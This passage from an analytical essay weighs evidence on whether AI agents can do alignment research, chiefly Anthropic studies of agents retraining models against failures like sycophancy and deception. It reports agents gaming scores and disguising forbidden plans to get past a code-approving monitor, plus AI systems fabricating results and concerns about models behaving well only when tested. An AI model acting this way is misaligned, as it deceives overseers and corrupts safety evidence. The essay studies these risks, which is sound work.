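gap closed = (score − untrained model's score) ÷ (1 − untrained model's score)

A model that starts at 0.4 and reaches 0.7 has closed half the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean across benchmarks, which falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve. The first version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gives these results for the best method on each failure:

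| Alignment failure | What the model does wrong | Methods proposed | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 221 | 26% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 188 | 39% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 200 | 40% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for needless advantage | 162 | 41% |
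| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | 209 | 57% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 170 | 60% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with disguised harmful requests | 152 | 67% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 151 | 79% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false when pressured | 163 | 82% |
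| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the user's real goal | 44 | 96% |

These averages can hide large differences between benchmarks. The best sycophancy method closed 68% of the gap on a benchmark about giving feedback and 33% on one about personal disputes. Its geometric mean across the three benchmarks was 26%, so it must have closed only about 8% on the third.

### Safeguards against false improvements

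The August design blocked several of April's tricks. Agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of predictions, and a separate program tested it on questions they never saw, so they couldn't extract labels by changing one answer at a time. A further benchmark for each failure was kept under a user account that the agents had no permission to read, and their instructions didn't name it.

Before training, the agent had to write a short paper describing its method, the reasons for it and the data it would use. The system froze this text before any results came in, so the agent couldn't revise it to fit them. One monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. Another rejected any method whose code differed materially from its description. If the agent edited approved code, it needed new approval.

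These checks address a common fault in the audited papers, where the text described methods that the code didn't implement. They don't prevent selection bias, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that each top score is biased upward because it is the best of roughly 150 noisy results.

Results on data not used in the selection are therefore more informative. For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. For each failure, the team then chose whichever of the leading methods had the best score on the hidden benchmark and gave it two more tests.

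One test applied the same method to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains persisted. The other test used Petri, an open-source auditing program in which a language model invents a scenario, talks to the model under test and tries to provoke the bad behavior. A judge then rates the worst behavior in the conversation from 1 (safest) to 10. The retrained models did better than those that had not been retrained on almost every type of failure and conversation length.

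Improvements in the audits didn't always match those on the benchmarks. In three-turn audits for prompt injection, the score fell from 8.7 to 2.1, or 86% of the way to a perfect 1. For deception, it fell from 7.5 to about 5.7, or 28% of the way, although the method had closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks. A deception method from the middle of the leaderboard did about as well in the audit as the winner. The later benchmark gains may have had little effect on behavior elsewhere, but Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of two failures, too few to be sure.

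The researchers also tested what happens when agents optimize only one benchmark. For prompt injection, the winning method closed 71% of the gap on the benchmark the agents optimized but only 2% on a second, and it made the model worse on a third. In a larger test on jailbreaks, almost none of the improvement carried over to other benchmarks. So a high score on a single alignment benchmark is poor evidence that an agent has fixed the underlying behavior.

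### What the training cost the models

Retraining a model to behave better can make it worse at other things, so the team rejected methods that significantly lowered scores on tests of general knowledge, grade-school mathematics or instruction following. Each test had 200 to 300 questions, so it could miss a drop of around 10 points.

Scores for following instructions fell on all ten failures, and on five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Each drop was within its margin of error, so the methods passed. But chance is unlikely to explain all ten drops, even though the tests used the same questions and some of the same models. The methods probably made the models somewhat worse at following instructions.

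The first version of the paper says the methods preserved general capability, while the later version says they largely preserved it. The new title also drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterized failures.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

The team paid 28 AI safety researchers to propose methods for the same benchmarks. Each had at least a year's experience in the field, with an average of 2.5 years, and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, and spent up to eight hours on each. The team then implemented the ideas and tested each with three random seeds.

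The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, in an average of 6.4 hours. On three of them, no human idea scored above zero once the team applied the checks on general ability.

The researchers couldn't see their results and try again, while the agents revised their methods over more than a hundred attempts. Someone who writes a training method without running it can't notice that a setting is wrong or that the model has become worse at mathematics. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. They see it as evidence for dividing the work, with people choosing the benchmarks, agents finding promising methods, and people refining those methods.

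For deception, the agents' lead over humans depends heavily on whether their best methods are compared with the average human idea or the best one. According to Anthropic, human ideas closed 20% of the gap on average, while the agents' best methods averaged 85% across several runs. But Anthropic also says that the best agent method did 20% better than the best human idea, which implies that the human idea closed roughly 60% to 70% of the gap at the first attempt. Both methods trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives to a plain question. The agent's version added pairs of examples that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one, so that the model would learn to correct falsehoods without contradicting everything.

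The team also compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either. Those agents tried a wider range of methods at first, but the difference disappeared within about 20 attempts. This is evidence that the agents didn't need a person to suggest a starting point for these problems, but not that they could do without human research, since every run began with a survey of published methods. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' proposals used a technique that built on one earlier paper.

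### The cheating that the monitors found

After each run, another monitor read the full record, including the agents' reasoning, and Opus 4.8 reviewed every case the monitor flagged. Opus 4.8 confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 records (2.4%), and the team excluded those 39.

In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping that noise would produce a higher score. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases, agents wrote training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight they tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the monitor that approved their code. Some cases fell into more than one group. Only one cheating attempt reached the top three for its failure, and none became a method that the team reported. The one that reached the top three was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked.

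The true rate could be higher, because the team didn't measure how many cases the monitor missed. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of them, since Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring or overfit the hidden data. The 2.4% can't be compared directly with the April study, which gave no overall rate and left open more ways to cheat.

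### Larger models and an early version of Claude

The main experiments fixed one failure at a time, which might have made others worse. In two further runs, 12 agents spent a week trying to improve a model on ten kinds of harm at once. The average Petri score fell from 6.20 to 4.92 for a model with 32 billion parameters and from 6.54 to 4.30 for one with 72 billion, and both models improved on all ten.

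The agents could have achieved much larger gains by making the model refuse more harmless requests. The team had anticipated this and rejected any method that measurably increased such refusals. This rule accounted for 69 of the 73 rejections on the smaller model. Without it, the agents' highest-scoring submission would have been a model that looked much safer but was less helpful.

Chen and colleagues also had agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. The agents could create training data but not change the training method. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, their best solution used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap in the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

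This experiment is the closest in either study to how a company might use such agents, and its result was far better than that of the failed trial on Sonnet 4. But in this experiment and the two week-long runs, the agents were trying to improve the Petri score, so Petri no longer served as an independent test. The comparison with the released model is also narrow, because Anthropic's full training has to do much more than reduce ten failures in one kind of audit. In addition, the early version had already learned from some alignment data.

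### Evidence from outside Anthropic

No independent replication of either study appears to have been published by early December 2026. Anthropic developed the agents, and its researchers designed the tests and reported the results. In the August study, Claude models also approved the code, conducted the audits and judged the behavior. Errors that Claude models share could therefore have passed several of these checks.

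The code for both studies is public, and outsiders can rerun the experiments on open models. They can't repeat the work on the early Opus 4.8, which Anthropic hasn't released. A useful replication would test the August methods with another company's auditor and with new benchmarks. It could also train the models further on other tasks to see whether the improvements last, which Chen and colleagues didn't check.

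The August study supports a stronger conclusion than the April one because its methods passed tests that the agents had neither seen nor optimized for. It shows that agents can reduce known, measurable kinds of misbehavior in small models. The agents had no signal to guide them on failures that no benchmark measures, including new or very rare ones.

In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) separates experiments from conceptual research into what developers should aim for and how to measure it. He considers experiments, such as finding out which training methods raise scores on an alignment benchmark, the most obvious fit for current AI. In both of Anthropic's studies, people had done the conceptual work before the agents began. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that alignment work without a clear score is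 more dangerous to delegate.

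## Whether the record supports relying on AI for alignment findings

### Research that a program can score

Wen and colleagues conclude from their April experiment that automated alignment research is already practical when a program can grade the outcome. They want to automate such work because researchers are scarce, and time spent on well-specified problems leaves less for vaguer ones that need human judgment more. Agents also cost less, at about $4 an hour in model fees in the August study by Chen and colleagues, who paid their human researchers $150 an hour.

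If agents can propose and test methods at that price, designing good tests becomes the bottleneck. Wen and colleagues want measures that agents can keep improving on without overfitting. They hope a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would help people train models on problems that no program can grade.

The record supports the claim about scored problems fairly well, since nearly all the results that held up when checked came from such problems. But designing the tests is hard. Wen and colleagues had tried to remove exploitable patterns beforehand, for example by balancing correct and incorrect solutions at every level of difficulty in the coding data. The agents found other patterns, and when the team patched the environment, the agents found ways around the patches.

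In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" research, they ask whether some measured quantity improved. In what he calls normal science, they ask whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean. People have a good record at this because they can keep testing hypotheses against new data and can check mathematics. Neither check is available for conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future. People can only evaluate it by thinking and arguing about it, and their record is much weaker.

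Alignment research includes all three kinds of research. Lowering a model's rate of sycophancy is number-go-up work. Discovering that a model trained to write insecure code also misbehaves elsewhere is normal science. Working out which threats to expect from future systems is mostly conceptual.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the first two, and would then use the automated researchers to find better ways of checking the third. For example, developers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then test whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reach them. A method of supervision that works there might also help people judge arguments about alignment.

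A LessWrong commenter on Carlsmith's essay *can we safely automate alignment research* objects that ordinary science also depends heavily on conceptual work. The commenter had found very different figures for how long neurotransmitters take to be reabsorbed, and choosing between them requires deciding what each experiment really measured. Carlsmith accepts that results need interpreting, but replies in the essay that rival interpretations often make predictions that further experiments can test. The rejected TabPFN paper shows that agents can misinterpret results, since its experiments were honestly reported but didn't support its conclusion.

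### The argument that alignment is different

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute focus on what happens when a company has to combine all its findings into an overall safety assessment. This assessment estimates the probability that the next model isn't scheming, or covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. In the plan they criticize, each generation of AI helps to assess the next, so one bad assessment could undermine all the later ones.

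The argument is meant to hold even if no AI researcher deliberately sabotages the work, though sabotage would call for much stronger checks. Researchers can measure alignment only through proxies, and judging what a proxy shows is hard to supervise. The remaining errors will tend to be ones that human reviewers miss, and they will be correlated, so a large body of evidence can create false confidence. In most sciences, later work would eventually expose the mistake, but in alignment research the first sign of it might be the behavior of a dangerous model already in use.

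### Measuring alignment by proxy

To judge whether a powerful model would cause serious harm, researchers use honesty tests, simulated scenarios, signals from inside the model and experiments on weaker models. They use these methods because giving the model a real chance to cause such harm would be unsafe.

In the August study, the best method for addressing deception did much better on the benchmarks than in the conversational audit, which shows how far two proxies can diverge. A model that recognizes a test might also behave well only while it is being tested, so in their runs on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the model more aware of evaluation.

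The best objection is that several imperfect proxies can be good enough when combined. The August methods improved behavior on hidden benchmarks, in audits and in larger models, and a superficial fix would probably have failed at least one of these tests. Developers can also compare test results with how models already in use behave, since the mistakes those models make are mostly survivable.

This is a good answer for known failures in current models. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and they call those evaluations proxies too. Bowkis and colleagues accept that researchers can test alignment methods on weaker models, but they doubt that success there guarantees success with models more capable than people, and nothing in the record can settle whether it does.

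### Judging what a proxy shows

Bowkis and colleagues call a task hard to supervise when human judgment on it is systematically wrong. Vague criteria alone don't make a task hard to supervise. Few people could define exactly what makes a picture show a bus, but they recognize one reliably. Part of the evidence Bowkis and colleagues give is that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed, without evidence, that light traveled through an invisible aether. Physicists gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905.

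The record is more encouraging than this example suggests. Both the expert who graded the TabPFN paper and the agent's own AI reviewer saw at once that the paper's conclusion didn't follow from its experiments. They judged this well, even though deciding what a set of experiments implies is a fuzzy task.

People can also make open-ended work easier to judge by agreeing on standards in advance. For *Into the Unknown*, scientists proposed a follow-up to an existing paper and listed the conditions a good one must meet. The agents readily produced work that looked like a follow-up paper, but none of it met the scientists' standard. The graders could recognize an inadequate attempt without knowing the answer to the research question. This is probably the best reason to doubt that alignment research is as hard to supervise as Bowkis and colleagues think.

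Grading papers against a list of criteria works less well when experts don't know what an adequate answer would look like. A list of conditions for convincingly showing that a new model is safe might omit the one that matters, and grading against the list wouldn't reveal the omission. Carlsmith also notes that alignment researchers disagree about which existing work is good. The premise therefore seems right for some important judgments but too pessimistic about alignment research in general.

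### Errors that reviewers miss

Human research contains errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI errors to be harder to find. Training a model on human approval removes only the mistakes people notice. Models may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Eventually, AI systems may produce arguments that people can't follow.

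Some of the record fits the first of these worries. When an AI reviewer's feedback called for more ablations, the Tokyo group's system fabricated some and its score went up. Alfaqeeh and colleagues labeled 256 numerical claims from 18 papers written by AI agents and found that about four in five of the unsupported numbers were real values from the wrong experiment, metric or run. A program that only checks whether a number appears somewhere in the agent's files would accept 87% to 95% of these misattributed numbers.

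Omissions may be even harder to detect. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to leading models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which Litvak had created by deleting information rather than inserting a mistake. Seven errors in one field are limited evidence, but agents' faults are often omissions. The agents in InnovationEval barely mentioned that they had picked their best runs, and Agent Laboratory changed the data without reporting it in its papers.

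On the other hand, people have caught many errors by checking run records, and Bowkis and colleagues concede that many current errors are relatively easy to catch. In *FARS*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave volunteer reviewers the code, logs and raw output behind papers by their automated system. The reviewers flagged integrity problems in 39 of 140 papers, mostly weak ones. Such flags appeared in 43.5% of the reviews that gave the lowest rating, 0, and in 2.0% of those that gave a 6, the highest rating any paper received.

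This pattern does not rule out that AI errors are concentrated in the most convincing papers, though one might then expect the opposite. A reviewer who finds invented results will naturally give a low rating, and nobody knows how many problems the reviewers of the better papers missed. A proper test of the premise would require planting errors, or identifying them by some other method, and then comparing how often reviewers catch them in work by models with more and less training on human approval. None of the studies in the record did this.

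### Human research also errs

A company that doesn't rely on AI for alignment research has to rely on people, and published human research often contains errors. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used an AI checker on 2,500 papers from ICLR, NeurIPS and the journal TMLR and found an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper. The share of NeurIPS papers with a potentially substantive mistake rose over the years. Alfaqeeh and colleagues report that a program recalculated roughly 250,000 p-values from psychology papers and found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a 2018 study that tried to reproduce 204 *Science* papers using materials requested from their authors and succeeded for 26% of them.

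These figures aren't directly comparable with the audits of AI papers, such as the one in which Beel and colleagues found that four in seven had wrong numbers. Inconsistent p-values, results that can't be reproduced and invented experiments are different problems, and the investigators looked for them in different ways.

A fair comparison would check human and AI papers against their code and logs in the same way, but no published audit appears to have done this. One obstacle is that human researchers rarely publish everything their experiments produced. Tang and colleagues based their review form on ICLR's, but they added the integrity audit for AI papers and didn't apply it to human ones.

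*Science or Slop?* (Lee et al., 2026) paired 390 AI-generated papers with human-written papers on the same problems and compared them on six measures, including how often later sections repeat earlier ones and how often a claim appears before the reasoning that should lead up to it. Together, the six measures identified the AI paper in 85.9% of pairs.

This is good evidence that the arguments in the AI papers were less well connected, but the measures don't test whether the results are true. Leading venues had also accepted all the human papers but had not filtered the AI papers in the same way, so selection may explain some of the difference.

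Human authors can also answer questions about their work. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes audits at the MLSys 2026 conference, where an AI agent identified problems, authors fixed or clarified them, and the agent checked the responses. An auditor can wrongly conclude that a sound result is false, and an author who remembers the experiment may be able to correct the mistake. When an AI agent did the research, its records can serve some of the same purpose, but only if they are complete and accurate.

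The comparison would also depend on which agent was tested. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) found mismatches between papers and their run records at rates from 17.9% for Claude Code to 77% for Kimi Code. The record therefore doesn't show whether AI research in general is less reliable than human research or equally reliable. It also doesn't show whether AI errors are harder to find than human errors, which is the comparison that matters most to Bowkis and colleagues.

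### How many errors a check leaves behind

Even a high error rate might be tolerable if checks removed most of the errors. Suppose agents produce 100 findings, 30 of them flawed, and an auditor passes or rejects each one, with equal accuracy on sound and flawed findings. The two accuracies below are those Liu and colleagues cite for an AI auditor given only the paper and for one also given the logs and code.

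| | Paper alone (53.7% accurate) | With logs and code (81.5% accurate) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound findings passed | 37.6 | 57.1 |
| Flawed findings passed | 13.9 | 5.6 |
| Sound findings rejected | 32.4 | 13.0 |
| Flawed share of passed findings | 27% | 9% |

Auditing the paper alone is almost useless, because it lowers the share of flawed findings only from 30% to 27% and rejects nearly half of the sound ones. Giving the auditor the run records as well works much better, but about one in eleven of the findings that pass is still flawed.

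The starting figure of 30 is only an illustration, and real auditors aren't equally accurate on sound and flawed work. In the 2025 version of the study behind these accuracies, the auditor with full records found 78% of faults and raised false alarms on 30% of sound projects. At those rates, about 12% of the findings it passed would be flawed.

A second check can help a lot if it makes different mistakes from the first. When one auditor with 81.5% accuracy checks the findings, 9% of those it passes are flawed. Requiring a second, independent auditor of the same accuracy to pass them too lowers that to about 2%, but it stays at 9% if the second auditor always makes the same mistakes as the first.

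### Errors that occur together

AI judges make many of the same mistakes. If *k* judges have an average correlation of *ρ* between their errors, they are worth about

*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models, which makes the panel worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of roughly 1,000 items, when independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a lower correlation, 0.21, among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5. Changing the model family, the style of the instructions or the training seed didn't eliminate the shared errors.

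Using several models still helps. In Litvak's experiment, all the systems together found 93 of the 100 planted errors, 22 more than the best one alone. Litvak didn't count false alarms, which also accumulate when reviewers pool their objections. A mixed group of AI reviewers is useful for finding problems, but their agreement that a finding is sound is weaker evidence than one would expect from the number of reviewers.

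Findings can share errors in the same way. Suppose a company concludes that a model is safe from ten findings, each with a 9% chance of being flawed after checking, and that the conclusion fails if five or more are flawed. If the flaws are independent, the conclusion has about a 0.1% chance of failing. If all ten findings share one possible flaw, they are either all sound or all flawed, and the chance is 9%, about 90 times as high.

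A shared assumption can also account for most of the risk, even if the findings are otherwise independent. If every finding relies on an assumption that has a 1% chance of being false, the conclusion has at least a 1% chance of failing, and a hundred more findings based on the same assumption wouldn't lower that minimum.

Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all assume the same theory of how an AI's persona shapes its behavior. Every experiment could be honest and every number correct, so all ten papers would pass an audit of their run records. How much papers depend on a shared assumption can also change suddenly. If the next model learned to interfere with its own training, every paper that had ruled out this possibility would fail at the same time.

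Agents tend to converge on similar work. In the August study, 95% of the methods they proposed for power seeking used preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Related Claude models also did much of the checking, which is the kind of dependence Bowkis and colleagues worry about.

The best objection to this premise is that human researchers also follow fashions, read the same papers and share assumptions. Convergence can also be a sensible response to evidence. On jailbreaks and on concealing uncertainty, the August agents switched to a different kind of training when it worked better. Nobody has measured whether the errors in agents' research are more correlated than the errors of separate human groups. But the calculation above doesn't depend on that comparison, because a company that treats dependent findings as independent will be overconfident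 whoever produced them, and AI makes it easy to produce many of them.

### Ideas, checked results and safety judgments

How much these errors matter depends on what people use the AI for. When it only supplies ideas, researchers can test them without trusting its reasoning, and a mistake usually wastes one test. According to Google DeepMind, Gary Peltz of Stanford University used its Co-Scientist system to look for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. The system suggested three, and two of them blocked fibrosis in tests on live human liver cells. Peltz's own two choices showed no benefit.

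The same applies when an agent suggests a training method, a possible threat or an objection to someone's argument. The main danger is that people assume a list of suggestions is complete. The record supports this use even for conceptual questions, as long as people treat the output as something to investigate.

Relying on a scored alignment finding requires tests the agent couldn't see or optimize for, a complete account of failed and repeated runs, and a check of the paper against the records. Software can do some of this. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that certifies a number only if the surrounding text points to the right source in the agent's files. Human annotators could trace 78 of the 85 numbers it certified. But it certified only about a quarter of the numbers the annotators evaluated, and most of the rest were also traceable, so people would still have to check many claims.

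A certified number can also come from a badly designed experiment. After all these checks, a company could reasonably rely on a claim such as "this method reduced deception on these tests in these models", but it would need more evidence to conclude that the method will make its next model honest.

Carlsmith considers a final safety judgment partly conceptual work, because someone must combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. He also points out that a company can try again if a flaw in capabilities research ruins a training run, but might not get a second attempt if the case for a model's safety is flawed.

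None of the studies in the record tested whether AI can reliably assess a model's safety. The closest evidence comes from the shadow evaluations, where agents ran experiments competently but misjudged what the results supported. That is a reason for caution, but two papers on other subjects can't show how well an AI would do at this task.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest several ways to find out more. Researchers could give agents the notes and logs of a finished project and see how well they continue it, or test whether agents can combine forecasts of related events correctly. One team could have an AI hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. Most of these experiments need questions with known answers, so people would still have to judge how far the results apply to a new and more capable model.
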